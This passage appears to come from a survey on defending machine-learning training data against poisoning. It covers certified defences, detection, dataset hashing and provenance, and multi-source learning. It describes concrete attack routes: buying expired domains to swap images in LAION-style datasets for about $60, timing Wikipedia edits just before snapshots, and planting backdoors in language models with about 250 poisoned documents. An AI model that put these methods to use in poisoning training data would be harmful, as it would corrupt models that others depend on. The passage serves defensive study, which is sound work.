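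They proved the conjecture for three simplified tasks, including one in which each class forms a round Gaussian cloud. They also gave a more general argument, which starts with two possible worlds that produce slightly different data and require different answers for the same picture. Let D be the total variation distance between the worlds, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. A learner needs at least on the order of 1/D clean examples to tell which world it is in. An attacker can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other by changing, on average, D·N of the N training examples. The more similar the worlds are, the more clean data the learner needs and the fewer poisons the attacker needs. This argument supports the conjecture but doesn't prove it for photographs.

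If the conjecture is true and the networks learn from as few examples as possible, partition aggregation is as good as any defence can be, up to a constant factor. Defenders can therefore try to improve it by training networks that need fewer examples. Wang and colleagues did this by changing only the data augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that adds variety to a small training set. Their networks needed about half as many CIFAR-10 images for the same accuracy, so they could use about twice as many parts, and the certificates roughly doubled. On traffic signs the certificates more than tripled.

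They also examined an apparent counterexample, a nearest-neighbour defence that had tolerated far more poisons than partition aggregation on CIFAR-10, though at low accuracy. Partition aggregation did about as well when they used a nearest-neighbour classifier for the individual votes, so the advantage had come from using a learner that needs less data.

The conjecture concerns one test picture at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture overestimates how much an attack can reduce overall accuracy, because the attacker has to choose a single set of poisons, and those that change one prediction may not change another.

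### Certificates from random noise

Developers can also limit the effect of one example by adding noise to the training. A small change to the data can then shift the probabilities of the possible results only by a limited amount, so a class that wins by a wide enough margin must still win after the change.

Early methods for proving a bound randomised the training data. One in effect flips each label with a fixed probability and takes the consensus prediction, which can be calculated exactly for linear classifiers. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 175 changed labels. Another adds Gaussian noise to the training images, and its certificate holds up to a certain amount of distortion, summed over the whole dataset. According to Levine and Feizi, the largest certificate reported for 13,007 handwritten digits amounted to two pixels of distortion.

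Later versions randomise the training algorithm, using methods from differential privacy. Computer scientists developed differential privacy to stop a published result from revealing whether any one person's record was in the data. A random procedure M satisfies it if, for any two neighbouring datasets X and X′ and any set of results B,

P(M(X) ∈ B) ≤ e^ε P(M(X′) ∈ B) + δ

Here ε measures privacy, not the poison rate. Neighbouring datasets can differ by one example or, for a poisoning certificate, by as many examples as the attacker may change. DP-SGD achieves differential privacy by training on random batches, limiting the length of each example's gradient and adding Gaussian noise at every step.

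A privacy guarantee gives a certificate if the winning class is far enough ahead. Suppose the winning class has a probability of at least p₁ and the runner-up at most p₂. After the attack, the winner's probability is at least e^(−ε)(p₁ − δ), and the probability that the answer is not the runner-up is at least e^(−ε)(1 − p₂ − δ). If these two bounds add up to more than 1, the winner must still be ahead. With p₁ = 0.7, p₂ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.01, they add up to 1.21, so the result is safe. With ε = 0.5, they add up to 0.90, so this test can't certify the result.

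### When the attacker also alters the test picture

Partition aggregation covers changes to the training data, but not the trigger that a backdoor attacker later adds to the picture. It can show that 40 poisoned images did not change the outcome of the networks' vote on a stop sign with a sticker, but the sticker might have fooled clean networks as well. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) states that such ensembles protect against backdoors, assuming the trigger would fail without poisoned training data. A certificate for the clean stop sign also doesn't apply to the sign with the sticker, because the sticker can change unpoisoned networks' votes and reduce the winning label's lead.

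A joint certificate covers every combination of a limited number of training changes and a limited change to the test picture. To get one, the developer has to combine different kinds of randomness from training and classification, and simple rules for adding up ε and δ make the guarantee much weaker than necessary. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (May 2026) instead keeps the whole privacy profile, which gives the smallest valid δ for every ε. This profile is the "dual" view of privacy, and a computer can combine profiles from very different procedures. The equivalent "primal" view describes how well a statistical test could tell the original dataset from the changed one, and leads directly to a certificate.

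Partition aggregation shows how this works. Pick one of N networks at random, add Gaussian noise to the test picture and let the network classify it. If the attacker has affected R of the N parts, the chance of picking an affected network is R/N, and in that case the proof allows the attacker to dictate the answer. Otherwise only the noise matters. If δ_b(ε) is the profile of the noise, the combined profile is

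δ_c(ε) = R/N + (1 − R/N)·δ_b(ε)

With 100 networks and 10 affected parts, δ_c never falls below 0.1. The same approach combines DP-SGD with noise on the test picture.

The experiments covered handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and they leave two large gaps. First, all the networks started from one already trained on ImageNet, and the certificates count only changes to the data used afterwards, so they don't cover poisons in ImageNet. Second, the permitted changes to the test picture can be tiny. One set of experiments on digits allowed a total length of 0.2, which is too small to cover a trigger that turns a single black pixel white, a change of length 1 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Certifying DP-SGD also requires training many models to estimate the probabilities.

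Proofs can contain mistakes too. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* reports that an earlier certificate for DP-SGD did not fully account for how the possible effect of poisoning grows with the number of poisoned examples, and corrects it.

### Exact certificates for labels

Certificates can be much larger if the attacker can change only labels. Levine and Feizi let every network use features learned from all the images, without their labels, and split only the labels among the networks. With 1,000 networks, each given about 50 CIFAR-10 labels, the vote was right 89% of the time, and for half of the test images it was guaranteed to stay right with up to 392 labels changed.

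That proof still assumes that one wrong label is enough to turn a network's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many it really takes. Their April 2026 paper has two parts. The first, ScaLabelCert, relies on a mathematical result that an extremely wide neural network behaves like a simpler kernel method. With two classes, labels yᵢ of +1 or −1 and strong enough regularisation, the prediction for a test picture t is

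sign(Σᵢ yᵢ Q(t, i))

where Q(t, i) measures the influence of training image i on t. The attacker's best strategy is then obvious: flip the label that contributes most to the current answer, then the next, until the sign changes. If the contributions are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and −1, the sum is 10. One flip reduces it to 4 and a second to −2, so the prediction survives exactly one flip. The number is exact because no other choice of labels could do better.

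The second part, EnsembleCert, starts from the known number of label flips needed to change each network's vote and finds the fewest flips that would change the overall result. Suppose ten networks vote eight to two and the winner would also win a tie. The attacker must change four votes. If each takes 20 flips, the result survives 79 flips, whereas the older proof guarantees only three.

In one CIFAR-10 experiment, an ensemble of ten networks certified half of the correctly classified test images against 219 label flips, while an ensemble of 1,000 networks of the same kind did so against only 173. A single model trained without partitioning the data still had some certified accuracy at 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels, the number FLIP used for its backdoor. Mohgaonkar and colleagues therefore question whether splitting the data so finely is worthwhile. Their results suggest that it can lose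 some of the robustness of a good learner, although Levine and Feizi's ensemble of 1,000 networks, which uses a different learner, has a higher median of 392 flips.

These certificates are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though the error for a real network shrinks as its width grows. On CIFAR-10, they covered only a linear network with one hidden layer, which took as input features that another network had learned from the unlabelled images. The guarantee suits a company that takes its own photographs and hires strangers to label them, but it doesn't cover cases where a website supplies both the picture and the caption.

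### What certified detection guarantees

Some researchers have tried to certify the detector instead of the classifier. CBD, a 2023 method, does this for finished models. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) explain in *RPP* that CBD's guarantee covers the detection of backdoored networks, and that the method doesn't identify the poisoned training images.

Their own method, published in February 2026, does check individual images. Its full name is Randomized Probability Perturbation, and it assumes that a trigger forces the same answer even when the picture is noisy. The defender first trains a network briefly on the suspect data, then adds Gaussian noise ε_j to each image J times (three in the main tests) and computes

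score(x) = (1/J) Σⱼ ‖p(x) − p(x + ε_j)‖_∞

where p is the list of class probabilities and ‖·‖_∞ picks out the largest change in any of them. A low score is suspicious. To set the threshold, the defender scores n clean images and chooses a value that only a share α of them fall below.

RPP comes with two separate guarantees. The false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(n + 1), or about 6% for α = 0.05 and n = 100, if the clean images in the dataset resemble the n verified ones. And the method is certain to flag a poisoned image if the trigger's length is at least

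σ(Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the noise strength, and p is the probability that the network assigns to the attacker's class when the trigger is present. ζ is an upper limit on the score of the poisoned image, and q is an upper limit on the chance that the noisy image without the trigger receives the attacker's class. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.05 and q = 0.3, the trigger's length must be about 2.1. The proof also assumes that noise always lowers the probability of the attacker's class.

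This is a much weaker assurance than a certified prediction. The condition depends on the trigger, which the defender doesn't know, so RPP can be guaranteed to catch certain attacks but can't establish that a dataset is free of poisons. It also sets no limit on the harm done by poisons it misses. In tests on CIFAR-10 with triggers of length 0.8 or more, it detected between 90.4% and 99.9% of the poisons, but the false alarm rate ranged from 5.9% to 29.6%. The highest rate is about five times the theoretical limit, so at least one condition of the proof can't have held in those tests. When Lin and colleagues used triggers shorter than 0.8 and poisoned more images to compensate, detection was still 99.7% on a balanced dataset but fell to 46.5% when the largest class was 200 times the size of the smallest.

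### The cost at web scale

At the 0.01% poison rate that Carlini and Terzis used for their CLIP backdoor, an attacker would poison 40,000 of the 400 million pairs in OpenAI's original training set. Partition aggregation can guarantee a prediction against 40,000 insertions only if the winning class leads by at least 80,000 votes. Even if every network agreed, that would take 80,000 networks with an average of 5,000 images each. If 60% voted for the winner and 20% for the runner-up, it would take 200,000 networks with an average of 2,000 images each.

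A larger dataset doesn't help if the attacker's share stays the same, because at a poison rate r each network can train on at most 1/(2r) images, whatever the total. At 0.01%, the limit is 5,000 images, or five for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. That is too few to train a useful version of CLIP from scratch.

Computing time is a lesser problem during training, because each image still goes to only one network. It becomes serious afterwards, when all 80,000 networks have to classify every image. At 100 megabytes each, the networks would also take up 8 terabytes.

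Training on 5,000 images is enough if each voter starts from a network that already recognises most things, but that network must be trained on data the attacker couldn't touch. In Levine and Feizi's label experiments, networks that started this way needed only about 50 labels each. If the starting network is trained on web data, a single poisoned set of features could cause all the voters to make errors together, so the proof no longer applies.

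### Are small certificates still worth having?

Supporters can reply that a certificate gives the minimum number of poisoned images an attacker needs, and that the actual number is usually higher. The proof assumes that one poisoned image can change a network's vote, while actual attacks need several. If each network took five, overturning a vote of 40 to 10 would take at least 75 poisoned images, although the certificate guarantees safety against only 14 or 15.

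Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, found that splitting the data and voting reduced the success of practical backdoor attacks on language models from between 40% and 48% to below 6%. For one task, in which a model chooses which software tools to use, their certificates covered changes to as much as 0.5% of the dataset. The drop in attack success is encouraging, but it was measured against particular attacks, and those who insist on a proven bound reject that kind of evidence.

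Small certificates are most useful against attacks that need very few poisons, such as Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single image with three poisons among three million examples. If those examples were split among ten networks, each would learn from 300,000, and a nine-to-one vote would be provably safe against three insertions. With 400 million examples, each network would learn from 40 million. Developers could train an ensemble of this size, and it would rule out the targeted attacks that need the fewest poisons.

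A developer can also treat a small certificate as a warning. Ghitu and Wicker suggest alerting users to the parts of an answer that a few poisoned examples could have changed, and a luggage scanner could send pictures with a narrow vote to a human inspector. But with 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and certificates required to cover ten changes, up to 54% of pictures might need inspection.

The reply is weaker when poisons take almost no effort to add. Someone who can post ten pictures on a website can probably post a thousand, so raising the requirement from one picture to ten may not deter anyone. The protection also lowers accuracy for every user. On CIFAR-10, protecting against nine insertions or deletions adds about 25 mistakes per hundred pictures. This tradeoff looks better if the developer assigns whole websites or contributors to the parts instead of single images, since a thousand pictures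 from one website then affect only one vote.

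## The view that the data supply should be secured first

Supporters of the fourth view would rather keep poisons out of the dataset than find them or limit their effect afterwards. A poison that is kept out does not need to be detected, however faint its trigger. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (2021) proposes authenticating the data and recording its origin instead of relying on statistical detectors, which miss some poisons and flag some clean data.

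Most research on poisoning simply assumes that the attacker can change part of the training data. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked how someone with little money or skill would do it to a dataset of several hundred million images. They found two ways, and ordinary security practice could largely close both. (Terzis, who attacked CLIP with Carlini in 2021, was also on this team.)

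### Pictures that change after a dataset lists them

Some datasets, such as LAION-5B, list only web addresses and captions, so a developer may download a picture months or years after the maintainer's software processed it. An attacker who has taken over the address by then can supply a different picture. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the developer see different versions of the same dataset.

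The attacker can change a website's pictures without breaking into it, by taking over its domain name, the part of an address that identifies the site. People lease these names, and when they stop paying, anyone else can take them over. The new owner controls only the pictures, because the captions stay as they were in the published list.

In 2022, the team looked up every domain in ten datasets, three of face photographs labeled with names and seven of captioned images. The table shows how much of each dataset was on expired domains and the minimum an attacker could have controlled for $1,000.

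| Dataset | Released | Images (millions) | On expired domains | Controllable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.32% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| Conceptual Captions 3M | 2018 | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 | 1.19% | 0.12% |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 | 1.51% | 0.10% |
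| LAION-1B-nolang | 2022 | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2022 | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.02% |
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.01% |

At 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M (about 41,000 images) or COYO-700M (about 75,000) for $60 a year. Older datasets are more vulnerable because more of their domains have expired, but new ones are vulnerable too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release an attacker could already have controlled 0.1% of it for less than $1,000.

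This kind of attack affects only people who download the pictures afterwards. To find out whether anyone still did, the researchers bought six expired domains from each dataset, answered every request with an error message, and logged the requests for a year. They counted a download only if one internet address requested at least 90% of the listed pictures on those domains and most of its requests were for pictures from that dataset. Even by this strict rule, they found more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

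They also tested whether an attacker who controls only the pictures can succeed, since Carlini and Terzis had assumed that the attacker writes the captions too. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they took 1,000 pictures whose captions contained a word such as "apple" and replaced them all with one unrelated picture. They did this for ten categories and trained a CLIP model on the result. The model assigned the attacker's category to six of the ten pictures. In a parallel test on the same model, a safety filter wrongly classified nine of ten harmless pictures as unsafe. Each attack used about 0.00025% of the dataset. The success rates are rough because they come from a single training run with twenty targets, but they show that an attacker can succeed without writing the captions.

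Carlini and colleagues found no sign that anyone had actually taken over domains to poison these datasets. In Conceptual Captions 3M, they searched for domains that had both changed hands and begun to serve different images. They found one, and its new owner was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, 175 million images had changed within about five months. They inspected a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changes. None looked malicious, though the sample could have missed a small attack.

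### Edits timed to a snapshot

Other datasets come as a snapshot, or saved copy, of a site that anyone can edit. Volunteers on Wikipedia usually revert vandalism quickly, but a snapshot taken before they do will keep it. Wikipedia published its snapshots on a known schedule and copied its articles in a predictable order. An attacker could therefore estimate when an article would be copied and edit it shortly before, an attack that Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

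"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical" used 18 months of edit histories, without making any edits, to estimate that at least 6.5% of malicious edits to the English Wikipedia would reach the snapshot if the attacker timed them well. For other languages, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. The 6.5% is most useful as the average chance that a single edit gets through. Someone who tried 1,000 articles could expect about 65 successes, and could try again at the next snapshot. The figure has also become known as the share of Wikipedia that an attacker could poison, but nobody could edit enough articles to poison that share without being blocked.

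This matters most for language models, which train on Wikipedia's text. Image datasets are less directly exposed, although some list many pictures from Wikipedia articles. Carlini and colleagues suggest that Common Crawl, the source of LAION's captions, may have a similar weakness.

They propose two remedies. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a page's turn will come. If moderators take Δ hours to revert an edit and the whole snapshot takes T hours, the protected share is

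1 − Δ/T

With an average Δ of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, that is about 90%. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply any corrections trusted moderators make in that time. The researchers estimate that waiting one day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Neither remedy helps when moderators don't recognise the edit as malicious. They can easily spot a vandalised paragraph, but will most likely leave a picture with a Narcissus trigger in place.

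### What a hash can and cannot do

A maintainer could prevent split-view poisoning by distributing the pictures themselves, but storage costs, privacy and copyright usually rule this out. The practical alternative is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file. If anyone changes even one pixel, the code changes. The maintainer computes hᵢ = H(xᵢ) for each picture xᵢ and publishes it in the list. The developer downloads a picture xᵢ′ from the same address and discards it unless

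H(xᵢ′) = hᵢ

With a strong hash function such as SHA-256, nobody can in practice make a different picture that passes the hash check. This guarantee is much stronger than any offered by the detectors in the earlier sections, and it doesn't depend on what the poison looks like.

However, pictures on the web often change for harmless reasons, because sites recompress them, crop them or upload larger versions. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 files of Conceptual Captions 3M with a new download in 2023. Of 3.3 million pictures, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. A developer who enforced the hash check would have discarded around 62% of the pictures still online, all of them false alarms if the changes were harmless.

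A perceptual hash, which gives similar pictures the same or nearly the same code, would keep more of the images. COYO-700M comes with such hashes. But attackers can alter a picture while preserving its perceptual hash. Attacks such as Narcissus and gradient matching may need little extra effort to do this, because they rely on small changes, which the hash is designed to ignore.

A cryptographic hash shows only that a picture is the same as it was when the maintainer computed the hash. If the picture was already poisoned, later downloads will contain the same poison and pass the check. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced a pool of 12.8 billion captioned images, took addresses and captions from Common Crawl archives going back to 2014 and downloaded the pictures afterwards. Its hashes record what the addresses returned at that point, possibly years after Common Crawl saved the captions, and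 a domain could have changed owners in between.

The reviewers who accepted Carlini and colleagues' paper for a security conference complained that the attack exposes no new flaw, since it works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked those checks. Both points seem right, and together they make a fairly good case for securing the data supply first, because the weakness was elementary and nearly everyone had it.

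### What maintainers have adopted

Carlini and colleagues contacted the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six now have SHA-256 hashes: the two Conceptual Captions datasets, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B. The team also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the download requests they had logged. The DataComp team published SHA-256 hashes for every image in its pool and cited the attack as the reason. But three web datasets that appeared after the first version of the paper (MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC) had no hashes.

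Published hashes protect a dataset only if developers check their downloads against them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them. The new check in img2dataset is optional. LAION-400M's maintainers also made their hashes optional, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to users who would rather have an accurate model than a secure one.

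LAION (2024) describes an unplanned benefit of the hashes that the organisation computed for LAION-5B in early 2023 in response to the attack. A year later, it compared them with lists of known illegal images, which allowed it to find the links to remove without anyone opening the pictures. The cleaned dataset is widely used. LAION's page for the English part showed 4,269 downloads in one month of 2026, but this figure counts downloads of the list and doesn't measure how many users then fetched the pictures or checked them.

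LAION relies on MD5, an older hash function, to keep altered or replaced pictures out of later downloads. *Trainwreck* (2023) advises against MD5 because an attacker may be able to pad a poisoned file until its hash matches the original's, and recommends SHA-256 or SHA-512 instead. The best-known attacks on MD5 produce two new files with the same hash, so they would mainly help someone who had also supplied the original picture. Using MD5 is still an avoidable weakness, since stronger hashes add so little overhead.

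### Records of where data came from

A hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but not who supplied it or who labelled it. Provenance records add this information. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) proposes the simplest version, in which the developer digitally signs each image together with its label. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it. If someone later changes the image or the label, the check fails, and the developer can go back to the last good version.

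Once the developer signs the data, an attacker can no longer alter it undetected, so any tampering has to happen before the signing. If an outsider alters a picture before it reaches honest labellers, the labellers will still label it correctly, which defeats BadNets but not a clean-label attack such as Narcissus. Signatures therefore make poisoning harder but do not prevent it. They do nothing against FLIP, in which dishonest labellers supply wrong labels, because the developer would sign those labels too.

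Records of origin are most useful once somebody has found a problem. If 40 poisoned images turn out to come from one website, a developer with these records can find and delete every other image from that site. Keeping the original examples also makes poison traceback possible. Some training methods also use the source labels to limit how much any one supplier can affect the model.

Developers may also want to know whether a model's training data included a dataset that later proved to be compromised. Trail of Bits' *Datasig* (2025) describes a tool for this, which reduces a dataset to a short fingerprint. It hashes every item and then applies MinHash, a method for estimating how much two sets overlap from a small sample of hash values. For each of several random orderings of all possible hashes, MinHash keeps the item that comes first. Two datasets A and B agree on that item with probability

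J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

so the share of orderings on which they agree is an estimate of J. This works well for recognising a dataset that someone has trimmed or extended. It is poorly suited to finding a few poisons. If an attacker replaces 25 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 images, J is still 0.999, and a fingerprint based on 128 orderings has only about a 12% chance of showing any difference. An ordinary hash of the whole dataset would always change, but it gives no idea by how much.

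### Official guidance

In May 2025, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published the guidance *AI Data Security* with partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies include both of the attacks that Carlini and colleagues described and call them viable threats to anyone who uses web-scale data. They still give Wikipedia's twice-monthly snapshots as an example of the timing problem.

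The agencies advise maintainers to publish a hash for every item, download the data again from time to time, and inspect or remove anything that has changed. They advise developers to check the hashes, discard whatever fails, and then keep the data in a signed record that lets people add entries but not alter old ones. Even a cropped or resized picture should get a new entry. If the record fails its check before a training run, the agencies advise stopping the run and auditing the data.

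Inspecting changed images could in theory save many that a strict hash check would discard. But this seems impractical for a dataset like LAION-400M, because it had 175 million changes in five months and human inspectors miss most faint poisons.

The agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed records, attached to an image file, of the image's origin and edits. They acknowledge that credentials can't establish whether the content is true, and an attacker can also sign a poisoned image. They want suppliers of data and models to certify that their products contain no known compromised data, but this certification wouldn't cover poison that nobody has found yet.

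Pages crawled directly from the web have no trusted original to hash. For these, the agencies repeat a suggestion from Carlini and colleagues to accept a picture and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. An attacker would then need many websites too, but an attacker with $1,000 can buy more than one domain. The rule would also exclude most pictures that only one site has published. The agencies think organisations that can't check such data properly should not use it until better infrastructure exists.

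In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025) similarly advises providers to publish hashes and downloaders to verify them. For targeted poisoning, which it describes as notoriously hard to defend against, it lists access controls, data sanitisation and records of provenance. It also suggests protecting a dataset's integrity after sanitising it. This order is sensible because signing unfiltered data would also preserve any poisoned examples in it. Neither document presents a secure supply as sufficient. The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend anomaly detection and ensembles of models, but concede that nobody can yet prescribe a precise method for filtering data at web scale.

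### Does an attacker need a share or a number?

The $60 figure is alarming only if poisoning 0.01% of a dataset is enough to do harm. Researchers often state the number of poisoned images an attack requires as a share of the dataset, which implies that a dataset ten times as large requires ten times as many. If the attacker needs a fixed number, a larger dataset offers no protection and may be easier to attack, because it draws on more websites.

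The most direct evidence from captioned images suggests that an attack's success depends more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the dataset. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes an attack on CLIP through its captions and tests it on datasets of different sizes, always at the same poison rate. Success rose steeply once there were enough poisons and then flattened out, whereas it should have stayed level if only the share mattered. For attacks on a single image, 35 poisons per image were about as effective as any larger number. The number needed varies, however, since the same attack required more poisons on a noisier dataset.

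Comparing older experiments is less helpful. Carlini and Terzis succeeded 40% of the time with three poisoned examples in three million, and a later team succeeded 60% of the time with 1,000 in 408 million. The later attack used over 300 times as many poisoned examples but only about two and a half times the share, which on its face suggests that the share matters more than the number. But the later team didn't look for the smallest number that would work, and their attacker couldn't write captions, so the two results can't settle the question.

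The attacker's target probably matters as well. NIST reports that attacks on a whole subpopulation, such as all pictures of a certain kind, need poisons in proportion to the subpopulation's size. Few clean examples bear on a single unusual picture, however large the dataset is, but a common category gains clean examples as the dataset grows, so the attacker may have to add more poisons. For text, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes, even though the larger models trained on far more data.

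The NSA, CISA and FBI suggest adding clean data, including slightly varied copies of existing examples, until it outnumbers the poisons. If a fixed number of poisons is enough for an attack to succeed, adding millions of pictures of other things will do little good, although adding more pictures like the ones under attack might help. A better training method could also make the extra data more useful. Under the lethal dose conjecture, the number of poisons that the best possible defence can tolerate grows in proportion to the dataset, so large datasets could offer protection that ordinary training may not be using.

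If an attack needs only a fixed number of poisoned images, securing the supply must also meet a high standard. For $60, an attacker could have bought control of 41,000 images in LAION-400M, about 40 times as many as each attack in the experiment used. A safeguard that blocked 90% of them would still have left the attacker with about 4,100, though not all of those would have had suitable captions.

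## What happens when an attacker controls some of the sources?

Researchers usually measure an attacker's power as a share of the images. In practice, an attacker controls a website, an account or a labelling job, and therefore everything that comes from it. Suppose a developer collects 1,000 images for each of 100 classes from 20 sources of equal size. Each source supplies 5,000 images, normally 50 per class. The owner of one malicious source controls 5% of the data and can choose how to divide the poisoned images among the classes.

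### A majority of poisons in one class

If the owner poisons 50 images in every class, 5% of each class is poisoned, which is the situation most filters are designed for. But the owner can instead label all 5,000 images "deer". The other 19 sources supply 950 real deer images, so the class then holds 5,950 images, 84% of them poisoned.

When poisoned images outnumber clean ones in a class, a filter that removes the minority removes the clean images. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both delete the real deer images. Deep k-NN would need more than 10,000 neighbours to outvote the poisons, far more than it can use without also deleting clean images. SCR can handle a poisoned majority, but only if it has trusted images of each class.

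A developer would probably notice a class six times as large as the others. A more careful attacker needs only 951 poisoned images for a majority and can leave the other 4,049 clean. The class is then twice its normal size, which would hardly stand out in web data, where some categories are far more common than others.

If the developer has recorded the sources, a simple remedy is to let no source supply more than 10% of a class. The attacker can then add at most 105 images to the 950 real deer, so the poisoned images are again a minority when the filters run. However, the limit also restricts honest specialist sources, such as a birdwatching site that has most of the available pictures of a rare species.

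Attackers are also restricted when the source they control supplies only some of the classes. *Efficient Backdoor Attacks for Deep Neural Networks in Real-world Scenarios* (2023) reports that earlier attacks succeeded less often as the number of those classes fell. If the source has only pictures of the target class, the attacker is limited to a clean-label attack.

### Poisons in one source or in many

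Poisons are easier to trace when they all come from one source. In the Narcissus test, Telltale flagged about 24 poisons and 300 clean images, too many false alarms to blame anyone for a single flag. But suppose 20 contributors had supplied 2,500 images each. An honest contributor would have about 15 flagged images, give or take four, while someone who had supplied all 25 poisons would have about 39, enough to expose them as the attacker.

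An attacker who owned all 20 accounts could put one or two poisoned images in each. Every account would then have about 16 flagged images, so none would look suspicious. The calculation also assumes that false alarms are spread evenly across honest contributors, but someone with unusual photographs could get more of them and look guilty.

### A malicious source as the trusted set

Many defences need a set of clean images. Abad and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic when the images must come from the training data itself. A developer who can't verify images one by one may take the trusted set from a single source that seems reputable, which can be a reasonable risk. If one source in 20 is entirely poisoned and the rest are clean, 100 images from a randomly chosen source have a 95% chance of all being clean, compared with less than 1% for 100 images drawn at random from the whole dataset.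 In the other 5% of cases, however, all 100 trusted images are poisoned.

Far fewer can do damage. In *META-SIFT*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) contaminated the trusted sets of five defences, and the table shows their results. I-BAU retrains a network to remove its backdoor, and MW-Net learns how much weight to give each training example.

| Defence | Poisons in the trusted set | Measure | Clean trusted set | Contaminated trusted set |
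|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency detector | 1 of 100 | Detection rate | 99.95% | 3.11% |
| MNTD | 10 of 1,000 | AUROC | 0.999 | 0.628 |
| Neural Cleanse, used for repair | 30 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 18.83% | 62.67% |
| I-BAU | 8 of 1,000 | Attack success rate | 12.58% | 81.82% |
| MW-Net | 20 of 100 | Accuracy | 91.18% | 81.84% |

I-BAU and Neural Cleanse both add a reconstructed trigger to some trusted images, keep the correct labels, and retrain the network on them so that it stops responding to the trigger. I-BAU adds the trigger to fewer images, so a handful of actual poisoned images can outweigh their effect.

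### Why pooling loses information

A developer with no trusted images can still use the fact that the data came from separate sources. Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020) worked out how much this helps in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*. PAC learning is the standard theory of when a method can learn reliably from random examples. They assume N sources with m examples each, all drawn from the same distribution. An attacker who can see all the data and knows the training method then replaces all the examples from a fixed share α of the sources. The learner succeeds if its average error approaches the lowest error possible for the chosen type of classifier.

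They proved that no method that pools the data and ignores the sources can guarantee this, no matter how many examples there are. The proof uses only two pictures, one common and one less common. Suppose 16 honest sources and 4 malicious ones supply 10,000 images each, and the less common picture, an otter, makes up 12.5% of the honest data. The pool then contains about 20,000 copies labelled "otter". The attacker can use 20,000 of its 40,000 images to add copies of the same picture labelled "beaver", and a method that uses only the pooled data then has no way to determine which label is right.

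In general, there is some distribution of data for which the error of a pooled method exceeds

α / (8(1 − α))

with a probability of more than 1 in 20. For α = 0.2, that is about 3%. This is a worst case and doesn't mean that every filter on pooled data must fail. But it does mean that no improvement to such a filter can make it reliable against every attacker of this strength.

Keeping the sources separate makes the otter easy to identify, because 16 sources label it an otter and 4 label it a beaver. The majority is right as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the sources.

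### The discrepancy filter

Real sources don't all contain the same picture, so Konstantinov and colleagues compare them through the errors that classifiers make on them. Let R̂ᵢ(h) be the error rate of classifier h on the data from source i. The discrepancy between two sources is the largest difference that any classifier in the chosen family H can produce:

d(Sᵢ, Sⱼ) = max over h in H of |R̂ᵢ(h) − R̂ⱼ(h)|

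The method has three steps:

1. Compute the discrepancy between every pair of sources.
2. Trust a source if its discrepancy from at least half of the others is below a threshold.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on all the data from the trusted sources.

Honest sources draw their data from the same distribution, so with enough data any classifier has nearly the same error rate on each of them, and they all pass the filter. A malicious source can also pass, but only if it is close to at least one honest source, so training on it can't change the average error much.

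Let k be the number of honest sources. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the error exceeds the best possible by at most

1/√(km) + α/√m

The first term is what the developer could expect from pooling the honest data alone. The second comes from the attack and disappears if every source is honest. The developer doesn't need to know α in advance. If the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt, the proof replaces α with its fourth root, although Konstantinov and colleagues suspect that a better proof would avoid this.

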